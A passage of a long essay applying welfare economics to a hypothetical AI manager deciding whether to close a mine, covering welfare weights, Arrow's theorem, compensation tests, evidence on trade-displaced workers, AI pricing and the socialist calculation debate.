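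This is convincing for large differences, since losing a livelihood clearly hurts more than a slightly late bus. The mine example requires much more precision, though. Suppose miners are stoical and use the survey scale sparingly, so that a three-point drop for them is as bad as a four-point drop for a commuter. Correcting for this would multiply the miners' loss by 4/3, enough to bring the plain sum to an exact tie. The correction has the same effect on the sum as a welfare weight. An AI manager that treats everyone's points as equal is therefore also using a set of weights, whether or not its designers discussed them.

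Different welfare formulas require different comparisons between people. The plain sum requires comparing changes in welfare, such as whether a miner loses more than a commuter gains. Maximin requires comparing levels of welfare to identify who is worst off, and it never uses the size of anyone's gain. A country could be confident about one kind of comparison and doubtful about the other.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

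An AI manager could try to avoid comparing people by asking every citizen to rank the options and then combining the rankings. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, studied this approach in 1951.

He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states in their modern form:

- The method works whatever rankings people submit.
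- It always produces a ranking of the options, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method satisfies all five.

Majority voting can fail to identify a best plan. Suppose three equally populous regions must choose between closing the mine, automating it and subsidising it. The north ranks closing first, then automating, then subsidising. The south ranks automating first, then subsidising, then closing. The east ranks subsidising first, then closing, then automating. Two of the three regions prefer closing to automating, two prefer automating to subsidising, and two prefer subsidising to closing. Whichever plan the manager picks, a majority prefers another, and a more capable AI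 could not avoid this because it follows logically from the rankings.

With only two options, the theorem does not apply, and majority voting meets all the conditions. A majority vote would close the mine by a hundred votes to one. But the vote would be the same whether the miners' welfare fell to 6.99 or to 0, because rankings don't show how much anyone would lose.

Sen found in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not alone solve the problem. If each person's scale is separate, multiplying all the miners' numbers by ten does not change their meaning, so a formula that must give the same verdict before and after cannot use their size. The numbers become useful only when they can be compared between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued that a social planner may be justified in using such comparisons.

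Comparing welfare between people avoids Arrow's result but still allows more than one formula. Blackorby and Bossert consider the case where both levels and differences of welfare are comparable. They require a formula to treat people alike, to approve any change that helps someone and harms no one, to ignore people whom the choice does not affect, and to avoid an extreme preference for inequality. Only the plain sum, possibly with a rule for breaking ties, and leximin meet these requirements. The mine closes under one and stays open under the other. If welfare also has a true zero, some of the intermediate formulas become possible again.

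Another way around Arrow's theorem is to have people grade each option, say from "terrible" to "excellent", and choose the one with the highest median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this meets Arrow's conditions, adapted for grades, and that Arrow came to take the idea seriously late in life. In the mine example, the median citizen is one of the million who gain a little, so if people graded each plan by their own welfare, the method could never favour the miners, however much they lost.

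### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick tested the plain sum of welfare by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising the sum would require everyone to sacrifice everything to the monster. An AI manager with that goal would close one mine after another to supply it, and total welfare would rise each time.

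The survey scale seems to exclude the monster only because the questionnaire doesn't let anyone score above 10. Someone who starts at 7 can gain at most 3 points, which is as much as one miner loses. A designer who chose another measure of welfare would lose that protection. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a measure that counts the smallest changes in pleasure a person can notice. On that measure, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income, so a manager using the plain sum would have a reason to send money to more sensitive people.

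Many people who can each be satisfied with little money could together have the same effect as a single utility monster, even on the 0 to 10 scale. Conversely, Sen pointed out in 1973 that if a disabled man gets half as much welfare from each pound as his neighbour does, maximising the plain sum gives him less money, although he is already worse off. Unlike the fictional utility monster, people who need more money than others to live equally well are common, including in some mining towns.

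Formulas that favour the badly off avoid the monster problem. With e = 2, no gain to someone who starts at 7, however large, makes up for two miners falling to 4. But these formulas have the opposite problem of giving too much weight to tiny gains for the worst off. With e = 2, raising one person from 0.0001 to 0.0002 adds 5,000 units, about nineteen times the margin that decides the mine example, so a manager could spend a whole region's budget on an improvement that the person would not notice.

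The formulas also don't settle who belongs in the sum. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) treats this as an assignment that someone has to make before any calculation starts. In Perrier's model, humans count automatically and AI systems count only if the assignment includes them. He does not claim that any current system has welfare. But if a country included AI systems that were cheap to run and easy to satisfy, a manager using the plain sum might close the mine to free electricity for more of them.

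### Whose goal the AI manager has

A ministry could choose any of these formulas and build an AI manager that applied it faithfully. Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom* why that would not be enough. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want, and they distinguish two kinds. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on anyone else, and social alignment if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

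Suppose a finance ministry wants to cut subsidies, and its AI manager closes the mine to do so. The system is directly aligned, since it did what its operator wanted. The miners' loss is an externality, a harm to people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system that causes some such harms, such as displacing jobs, may still be worth having if the balance of benefits and harms is the one society would choose.

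They describe that balance with a social welfare function, such as the plain sum or maximin. The idea appeals to AI developers, they note, because training already consists largely of maximising a number. They warn that a bad welfare function does harm even when the people who impose it mean well, and that an operator who sincerely wants to serve society but is mistaken about what it prefers becomes a dictator.

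Because people disagree and Arrow's theorem limits how their disagreements can be resolved, Korinek and Balwit propose that AI systems respect the comparisons on which there is general or nearly general agreement, rather than follow a complete formula. This is enough to decide the easy cases. Every formula in the table would permit closing the mine if the miners could move straight to equally good jobs, and would forbid it if the closure helped nobody. But reasonable formulas conflict on the actual proposal, in which 10,000 people fall to 4 and a million rise to 7.04, so an AI manager that followed only agreed preferences would have no instruction. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts to governance, which raises the separate question of who should set the weights.

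### Why data cannot supply the weights

A capable enough AI manager could learn most of what bears on the decision, including how much worse off the miners would be and how many other people would gain, but it probably couldn't work out the weights for itself.

It could also measure how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. The Treasury's formula linking income to life satisfaction estimates this. Even a plain sum of welfare then favours the poor, because a pound adds more to their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normative economics distinguishes this empirical fact about individuals from the ethical principle of giving priority to people with low welfare. The two are easy to confuse because economists often write both with the same algebra. An engineer could estimate e = 1 from income data and then use it to weigh one person's welfare against another's, which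 would build in a moral view that nobody had defended.

Other data have similar gaps. People's insurance purchases show how cautious they are about risks in their own lives, but turning that caution into welfare weights requires Harsanyi's disputed premises. Past subsidies show how much governments have favoured miners, but some of that favour reflects successful lobbying. Pollsters could ask people how much extra weight the miners deserve, but the average answer would only measure public opinion. A manager that adopted the average would already have decided that a miner's answer should count the same as anyone else's.

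Leaving every weight at 1 is also a choice, because it counts a point the same whether it goes to someone at 2 or someone at 9, which prioritarians reject. Given the same perfect data about every person in the country, an AI manager with e = 1 would close the mine, while one with e = 2 would keep it open. Both would predict the same effects on each person, but they would differ on the moral question of whether so many small gains can justify so large a loss.

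## When an industry may be sacrificed for the greater good

Someone who wants to close the mine doesn't have to settle which welfare formula is right. They can also argue from what the winners could afford and from what countries already do:

1. Closing the mine raises aggregate welfare.
2. The people who gain could compensate the miners and still be better off.
3. Societies already accept losses like these when trade or new technology causes them.
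4. So an AI manager may impose them.

The first premise holds only under some social welfare functions. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that it is enough for the winners to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do, and that an AI manager may do whatever markets and elected governments do.

### The mine in money

Suppose that closing the mine brings each of a million people €200 a year and costs each of the 10,000 miners €15,000 a year in pay. The winners gain €200 million a year and the miners lose €150 million. If the state taxes each winner €150 a year and gives the money to the miners, every miner has as much as before, every winner keeps €50, and the country is €50 million a year better off.

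Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. Closing the mine and paying the miners is one, at least if money is all that matters. Hardly anyone objects to them, but almost every real policy hurts somebody, so a government that made only Pareto improvements would do very little.

In 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and repay those who lost (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). John Hicks took up the idea the same year, and it became known as the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test. A change passes if the winners could repay the losers and still be better off. Kaldor left it to politicians to decide whether the winners should actually pay.

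| | Each of the million | Each miner | Whole country | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine closes, nobody pays | +€200 | −€15,000 | +€50 million | Yes |
| Mine closes, winners pay | +€50 | €0 | +€50 million | Yes |

The test gives the same result whether or not the winners actually compensate the miners. Amartya Sen objected that this makes it either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners pay, the change is already a Pareto improvement and needs no further test. If they don't, it is hard to see why a payment the miners never receive should make the closure acceptable to them.

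Passing the test doesn't establish the first premise either, because a euro matters more to someone who has lost half their income. Suppose everyone starts on €30,000 a year. Under the UK Treasury's formula linking income to life satisfaction, an extra €200 adds about 0.013 points to a person's score, and losing €15,000 takes away about 1.36. The million winners gain roughly 13,000 points and the miners lose roughly 13,600. Aggregate welfare falls, even as a plain sum, while the country gets €50 million richer. (The million gained about three times as much each in the earlier version of the example, where the money went on clinics and buses.)

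The second premise also becomes doubtful once the miners' losses include more than pay. On the Treasury's figures, a miner on €30,000 who stayed out of work would need about €7,900 a year on top of his full pay. Compensating all 10,000 miners would cost €229 million, which is more than the €200 million the winners have gained. So the closure passes the test if the miners soon find work they like as much, and fails if they stay unemployed.

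Paying compensation has its own costs, such as officials' salaries and the work people give up when taxes rise. If these exceed 33 cents for each euro that reaches a miner, the €50 million surplus disappears.

Some economists defend leaving the losers uncompensated by arguing that one set of officials should make the economy as productive as possible, and another should share the proceeds through general taxes and benefits. This is reasonable where the second set does its job. The case for closing the mine therefore depends on the tax and benefit system, and an AI manager that checks only productivity has no grounds for calling the closure acceptable.

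### A test that can reverse itself

The compensation test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A change can pass the test, and once the change has been made, undoing it can pass too.

Suppose a mining village and a city trade coal and food by the truckload. While the mine is open, the village has two loads of coal and the city has one load of food. If the mine closes and the land becomes a farm, the village has one load of coal and the city has two loads of food. Both places would rather have one load of each than two loads of the same thing.

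Closing the mine helps the city and hurts the village, but it passes the test because the city could give the village a load of food. The village would then have one load of coal and one of food, which it prefers to its original two loads of coal, and the city would still have the one load of food it started with.

Now suppose the mine has closed and the city has kept all the food. Reopening would help the village and hurt the city. But the village could then give the city a load of coal. The city would have one load of food and one of coal, which it prefers to two loads of food, and the village would still have one load of coal. So reopening also passes the test, and an AI manager that followed the test would keep closing and reopening the mine.

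Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This prevents a change and its reversal from both being approved, but W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that a longer series of changes can still lead back to the start. Actual compensation works better in this example. If the city hands over the food when the mine closes, reopening the mine can no longer help one side without hurting the other, provided that a city with only one load would choose food.

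### Whether small gains can outweigh a grave loss

Payment also matters morally, because it removes the complaint that some people lose so that others can gain. John Rawls made that complaint against utilitarianism in 1971, writing that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense for one person to put up with a painful operation for the sake of years of good health, because the same person gets the benefit. Utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if the miners and the million were one person, but the benefit goes to someone other than the miner who gives up €15,000.

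Robert Nozick made a similar argument in 1974, but his view of taxation counts against the miners. He thought that taxing people's earnings to benefit others also used those people as a means, so he would have opposed both the subsidy that keeps the mine open and the tax that would pay the miners once it closed.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon says we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because each viewer can object only to missing part of a match, and nobody suffers the combined disappointment of millions.

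On this approach, the manager compares one person's objection with another's. A miner can object to the closure because it costs him €15,000 a year. The strongest objection to keeping the mine open is that it costs somebody €200. The miner's objection is 75 times as large, so the mine stays open, and it would stay open if a billion people stood to gain €200 each. (The ratio is also 75 in life satisfaction, with 3 points against 0.04.)

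Much depends on how the gains are spread. If the 40,000 points of benefit came from new clinics raising 10,000 sick people from 4 to 8, each patient would have more at stake than a miner, so Scanlon's approach would favour closing the mine. An AI manager that stored only the average gain of 0.04 could not make this comparison.

Alastair Norcross defended adding up losses across people in 1997 by pointing out that we already trade lives for convenience, since a lower speed limit would save some people and slow everyone else down slightly. He also argued that one person's terrible loss seems less bad than a slightly smaller loss for a great many people, which seems less bad than a still smaller loss for many more. After enough steps, the terrible loss is less bad than a huge number of headaches. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step was wrong, or deny that "worse than" carries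 over from one step to the next.

For an AI manager, the most important reply is that repeated changes can compensate the people who lose from any one of them. Suppose a country has 101 sectors of 10,000 people each, and the manager shrinks them one after another on the same terms as the mine. Each person loses €15,000 a year when their own sector shrinks and gains €200 a year from each of the other 100 changes, or €20,000 a year in total. Everybody ends up €5,000 a year better off. A manager that compared objections case by case would have blocked every change. Hicks made a similar argument in 1941, that a society that kept making such changes would probably leave almost everyone better off in the long run.

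Scanlon's defenders can answer that he was assessing general principles, and that people would have good reason to accept a principle that leaves each of them €5,000 richer. That seems right, but the answer works only if different people bear the losses each time. The same families lose three times if the manager closes the mine, then the power station beside it, then the railway that served both.

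Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, look for a middle position. They would add claims together, but only those large enough to be relevant to the most serious claim on the other side. On this view, many broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of sore throats could. A gain worth one seventy-fifth of the miner's loss seems too small to count, like a sore throat. But somebody has to set the threshold, and a manager could get around it by presenting a hundred closures as a single plan, so that each person's total gain looks large.

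None of these replies shows that a single uncompensated closure is fair to the miners. Norcross's chain supports the claim that enough small gains can outweigh a grave loss, but it does not show how many are needed. The repetition argument depends on who loses next time.

### Losses that somebody chose

The third premise rests on what societies already accept. When foreign competition closes a mine, most people do not think anyone has wronged the miners. Friedrich Hayek argued that market outcomes are neither just nor unjust, because nobody intended them. That defence does not apply to an AI manager, because it chooses who loses.

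Governments already influence which industries lose, because they write the rules of markets, including tariffs, bankruptcy law and the terms of trade agreements. Leibenluft notes that the United States did not activate special safeguards that might have slowed the surge of Chinese imports after 2001. Officials who decline to use a safeguard have also made a choice, even if they never see a list of the factories that will close.

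The manager also doesn't have to be using the miners. The miners' loss is a side effect of the plan, because the taxpayers would still get their €200 if the miners all found equally good jobs the next morning. Many moral traditions treat a foreseen side effect as less serious than deliberate harm. If Susan Calvin is right about Asimov's Machines, the harm they caused was deliberate, because their plan depended on their opponents losing their positions.

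An AI manager would know more than a human minister about who will lose, and it would have more alternatives. A minister who signs a trade agreement can honestly say she didn't know which towns would suffer, but a manager that has forecast each miner's losses can't. It could also have closed the mine over ten years, much as Germany negotiated a gradual exit from coal, or set aside money for compensation first. Because the manager chose the closure and could have paid the miner, he has a stronger claim to compensation, though his loss is no greater.

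People also seem to care about the cause of a job loss. Leibenluft cites the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that voters in the 2004 US election punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had refused more of the workers who applied for help. So at least some of the acceptance in the third premise depended on help for the losers.

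### What happened to workers after 2001

The best evidence on what follows such losses comes from the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that the damage stayed where the factories had been. Many economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the harm more thinly.

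Their later paper, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), separates what happened to those places from what happened to the people in them. It uses government records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, and compares areas whose industries faced a large rise in Chinese imports with areas where the rise was smaller.

The places recovered after 2010, when growth in other jobs more than made up for the continuing loss of manufacturing jobs. But most of the new jobs went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that moves by former factory workers into other sectors accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing employment and 6% of the growth elsewhere. By 2019, 62% of the net growth in jobs was in the lowest-paid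 third.

Most of the former factory workers did not move away. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to imports (a common measure of the difference between a typical area and a hard-hit one), the share of them in work was about one percentage point lower by 2010, though most of that gap had closed by 2019. The share working in another area was 1.63 points lower, although textbooks predicted a rise. Workers who had started on low pay did worst, largely because they became less likely to move into well-paid jobs, while the best-paid third had nearly caught up by 2019. On average, Autor and colleagues write, the workers "age in place" without fully recovering their lost earnings.

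A one-percentage-point fall in employment is not a catastrophe for the average factory worker, and comparing areas can't show whether the country as a whole gained. Chinese imports also lowered prices for everyone, including the workers who lost their jobs. The research therefore leaves the first premise open. But it is evidence against the hope that different groups will take turns bearing the losses, because for nearly two decades the losses fell most heavily on people who were already badly paid.

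It also shows how an AI manager could misjudge its own results. If the manager closed the mine and checked the town's employment figures fifteen years later, it might find more jobs than before and record the closure as a success. But those jobs might have gone to newcomers or the children of the miners' neighbours, while many of the miners were still earning less. The manager would have to track the miners' own earnings over those years to learn how the closure affected them.

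### What the promised compensation delivered

The United States promised to compensate people who lost their jobs to imports. President Kennedy won support for lower tariffs in 1962 partly by creating Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered these workers income support, free training and help with moving. According to Leibenluft, unions called the programme "burial insurance", and officials turned down all 26 applications in its first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years.

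Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. As of March 2026, it was serving only workers whom officials had approved earlier, and the second Trump administration had proposed ending it altogether.

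Researchers can't easily tell whether the programme helped the people it reached, because workers who sign up for retraining may differ from those who don't. In an evaluation published in 2012, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers over four years. It estimated that the programme caused a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, mainly because people earned little while they trained. The period included a deep recession, and Mathematica acknowledged that four years might have been too short to show the full benefits of training.

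Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, made a better comparison, using 20 years of earnings records for similar workers who differed mainly in whether a lenient or a strict government investigator had handled their application. Some investigators approved far more cases than others from the same industry, and which one a group of workers got was nearly random. Workers who got the help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained and then earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The advantage faded with time in states where training was short.

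In a related study, Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive examined wage insurance, which paid workers over 50 part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Comparing people just above and below the age limit, they found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost.

So help of this kind can work, and Hyman's study design makes his result more convincing than that of the 2012 evaluation. But the help still falls well short of full compensation. A miner who loses €15,000 a year loses €150,000 over ten years, and a programme as effective as the one Hyman studied would replace at most about a third of that. The larger failure was that most of the losers got nothing. The American winners could perhaps have repaid the losers, and for sixty years politicians said that they would, but the compensation test would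 have given the same answer throughout, whether or not the losers were paid.

An AI manager could more reliably keep a promise to compensate miners if the law required it to pay them before closing the mine. If a government paid only afterwards, the miners would have to trust it when they had the least power to enforce the promise.

### Slowing AI down or paying the people it displaces

Economists now face the same choices over jobs that AI replaces. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) asks how a company that cares about more than profit should price an AI that can do a human job. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, one of the companies whose stated mission prompted the question. The price determines how fast an occupation shrinks. A lower price brings the AI to more customers but also pushes wages down faster.

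They start from a standard rule for a company with no rivals and add a term for its motives:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises. A company that wants only profit has M = 1. Caring about the total benefit to society pulls M towards 0, where the price equals MC. Caring about workers whose wages fall below their old level pushes M up, possibly above 1. Caring about poorer households can push M either way, depending on whose jobs the AI replaces.

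Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that an AI could do the work of each at half the cost. A company that wanted only profit would at first charge about 32% above cost, while one that also valued total benefit would charge about 15%. Giving extra weight to poorer households, at the level the US tax system implies, raised the markup on AI that replaces the lowest-paid jobs by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even making those weights ten times as strong raised it by just about one point.

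Low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. An AI manager that used welfare weights based on household income would therefore give cashiers as a group very little protection, however much each one lost.

Instead, the separate penalty for cutting anyone's wages protected workers. A company that gave weight to profit, total benefit, poorer households and stable wages would at first charge 33% above cost for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces the highest-paid. Both markups would move to 20% in the long run, as workers left the threatened occupations. The penalty partly reflects Scanlon's view that a large loss to one person matters in its own right, but the model still adds up the losses and trades them against profit. Lehr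 and Restrepo make clear that they assumed the size of the penalty.

Their timetable also deserves some caution. They assume that 4% of workers leave a threatened occupation each year, so half would remain after 17 years. The penalty fades as workers leave, but the American factory workers who left manufacturing often went to worse-paid jobs. An AI manager that stopped counting workers once they left would miss much of the loss.

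Lehr and Restrepo conclude that taxing AI to protect workers would usually be a mistake, because a company without rivals already keeps its prices high and its output low. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, companies automate too much because each one ignores that the workers it lays off have less to spend at other companies. Only a tax on automation fully corrects this. Retraining and giving workers shares in companies help in part, while a universal basic income reduces the losses without changing companies' incentive to automate. The two models differ mainly on whether the market produces too little AI or too much, and the answer probably varies by industry. An AI manager would have to find out which is true of an industry before choosing a policy.

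The cost of compensation also depends on how many people lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose pay rises because of AI, which funds payments to workers whom AI replaces. If total wages grow, a tax that keeps the ratio between the two groups' pay unchanged leaves both better off. But the more displaced workers there are for each winner, the higher the tax needed to keep them at their old wage. In the mine example there are a hundred winners for every miner, so €150 from each winner is enough. If there were ten, each would have to pay €1,500.

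*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), from Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It judges them on welfare, resilience, feasibility and how well they would hold up in different futures. It also considers people's agency and democratic power, which the compensation test ignores.

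*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, covers 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, under which people with low incomes receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. This would avoid the main failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance, because nobody would have to prove why they had lost their job. But the payments would depend on people's current income, not on how much income they had lost. If the state made up half of any shortfall below €20,000, a miner whose income fell from €30,000 to €15,000 would get €2,500, a sixth of his loss.

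With €200 million in gains, the state could afford to add a larger payment for miners alone that would replace their wages. But if the AI manager set the amount, the miners' agency would still be a problem, because they would depend for their income on the system that had closed their mine, and it could later decide that the money would do more good elsewhere.

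## Whether an AI can know enough to plan an economy

So far, the numbers in the mine example have been given: 10,000 miners would lose 3 points each, and a million other people would gain 0.04 each. A real AI manager would have to find out those numbers, as well as what the mine's coal is worth, which factories could do without it and what else the miners could make. In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner can know such things.

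### Prices, trial and error, and local knowledge

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that planners need market prices. Suppose a country can generate electricity by burning coal or by building a dam. The coal plan uses up miners' time and railway wagons, while the dam uses up concrete and engineers' time. A planner can't tell which plan costs less without measuring all of these in one unit, usually money. Mises argued that meaningful prices for mines, wagons and dams arise only when private owners trade them, so a state that owned everything would have no such prices for comparing the plans.

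Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. They would announce a price for coal and have every state firm treat it as fixed. If coal ran short they would raise the price, and if it piled up they would lower it. Fernández Salguero notes in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm.

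Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that a planner who had all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but objected that no planner ever has them. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics leave this knowledge out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A table might record 400,000 tonnes of coal but not that one seam floods every spring and that only the foreman knows which pump to start. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. The cotton buyers in Asimov's story, for example, couldn't explain what they were feeling for.

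According to Hayek, prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and users all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. He later added that competition also creates knowledge. Nobody knows whether growers would pay to heat their greenhouses with warm water from a disused mine until somebody offers it.

### What more computing power solves

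The legal scholar Feng Xiang, whom Robson and Tosi quote in *AI and Political Economy*, sees AI as the first real alternative to market signals, because it can process so much information. Processing power was indeed a bottleneck for Lange's proposal. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To deliver 95 tonnes of steel to builders, the country must make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal, because mining the coal uses up 5 tonnes of steel. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote the general problem as

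x = Ax + d

where d is what final users want, A lists what each good takes to make, and x is what the country must produce. With two goods, a planner can solve this on paper. With a million goods there are a million equations, which was hopeless in 1936 but is feasible now.

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the planned economy. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the CIA set up a task force in response. Lange later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

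A planner with a computer can also overcome part of the problem Mises raised. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that a planner with a clear goal and full knowledge of the available technology can calculate a value for each scarce resource without anyone trading it. The value of coal, for example, is how much closer to the goal one more tonne would bring the country. An AI manager's goal would be a social welfare function, so coal could have one value under a plain sum of welfare and another under a formula that favours the badly off. Economists also disagree about whether calculated values are enough. Gmeiner (2020) describes an exchange in which Leland Yeager argued that planning would be possible if someone could centralise the knowledge that prices carry. Joseph Salerno replied that without private property people aren't free to act, so the allocation would be different.

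Computing power alone does not solve the problem Hayek described. A faster machine solves the coal and steel equations sooner, but somebody still has to supply the half tonne and the tenth that go into them. If a foreman has found a way to make steel with less coal and the planner doesn't know, the planner's answer will be wrong however precisely the machine calculates it.

A test of planning can easily leave out this difficulty. In a recent simulation described by Fernández Salguero, a computer planner and a simulated market each ran the same invented economies of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading abilities. But the planner worked from the full table of what each sector needs from the others, which the market's firms did not use. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firm at all. Fernández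 Salguero concludes that the result doesn't establish that planning is better, and he is right, since the planner began with the knowledge that Hayek thought it could not get.

An AI manager could leave most markets running and decide only a few large questions, such as which industries receive subsidies. It could then look up the price of coal instead of calculating it, so Mises's objection would mostly no longer apply. Hayek's still would, because the manager couldn't learn from the price of coal what miners would do if their mine closed, or how hard they would take it.

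### Moving local knowledge to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter written for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is the most direct challenge to Hayek. It argues that AI weakens his case in two ways. AI turns know-how into data that can be transferred, for instance by learning from sensors, recorded conversations and the eye movements of experts. AI also lets one decision-maker take in far more information at once.

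Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. At first, only the manager can hold her knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes. She should then own the café, because an owner keeps something if she falls out with headquarters and so has more reason to learn her customers' tastes. Once AI can copy that knowledge to headquarters, coordinating the cafés may be worth more than her extra effort. Central ownership is certain to do better when

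λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that value she could realise without headquarters. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, central ownership does better whenever joint direction raises the value of her effort by more than 60%. In a version with many managers, a headquarters that can process only half of its sites needs twice as large a λ as one that can process them all, a disadvantage that more capable AI removes.

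Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. They also cite Walmart, which linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

But these are firms, and a firm's headquarters gets much of its knowledge from outside. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other companies buy and sell lorries, and if its planners misjudge what shoppers want, it loses money to a rival. An AI manager for a whole economy might have no rival. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the chapter, also doubts that a model of one organisation can support conclusions about command economies. He adds that AI could move knowledge away from the centre too.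 Head offices hold plenty of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need a head office.

DBx (2026), a blogger, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not because planners lacked intelligence. DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far, because an abacus can't learn a trade from recordings of people practising it. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI does worse on rare cases with little data. Most closures are like this. A mine, for example, closes only once, and its seams, families and bus routes differ from those of other mines.

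The foreman also has less reason to learn about the pumps, or to mention what he learns, if he knows that the AI manager will copy his knowledge and may then do without him. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation can weaken people's incentive to build skills. The manager's local knowledge might therefore be excellent at first, because it came from people who learned their jobs under the old system, but then go out of date. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, still considers decentralisation desirable, though he thinks governments may now need to regulate to preserve it.

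### Reports that decide who closes

People who have the knowledge may also lie about it. The economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers in the 1950s, found that they routinely hid spare capacity so that planners would set them easier targets. If an AI manager closed mines according to their costs and reserves, every mine's operator would have a reason to report low costs and large reserves.

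Reports about welfare are even easier to distort. If the miners said their welfare would fall to 2 instead of 4, their reported loss would be 50,000 points. That is more than the other million people's gain of 40,000, so a manager using the plain sum would keep the mine open. The million could respond by exaggerating how much the new clinics and buses would help them.

Economists have designed rules, known as Groves mechanisms, under which people do best by reporting truthfully. Anyone whose report changes the decision has to pay what that change costs everybody else. In the money version of the example, closure is worth €200 million a year to the winners and costs the miners €150 million. If one person spoke for all the miners and claimed a loss of €250 million, the mine would stay open, but the miners would owe €200 million for jobs worth €150 million to them, so they would do better to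 report their true loss.

This protection fails if the miners report separately and agree to exaggerate their losses, which a union could quickly organise. Suppose each of the 10,000 claims to lose €25,000 instead of €15,000. The claims again total €250 million and the mine stays open, but no single miner's claim changed the outcome, so nobody pays anything.

Compensation also gives miners a reason to overstate their losses. If the state pays whatever they report, they gain by claiming up to €199 million, because the mine would still close at that figure. The manager could instead base payments on tax records, which are harder to fake but leave out everything a job is worth beyond its pay.

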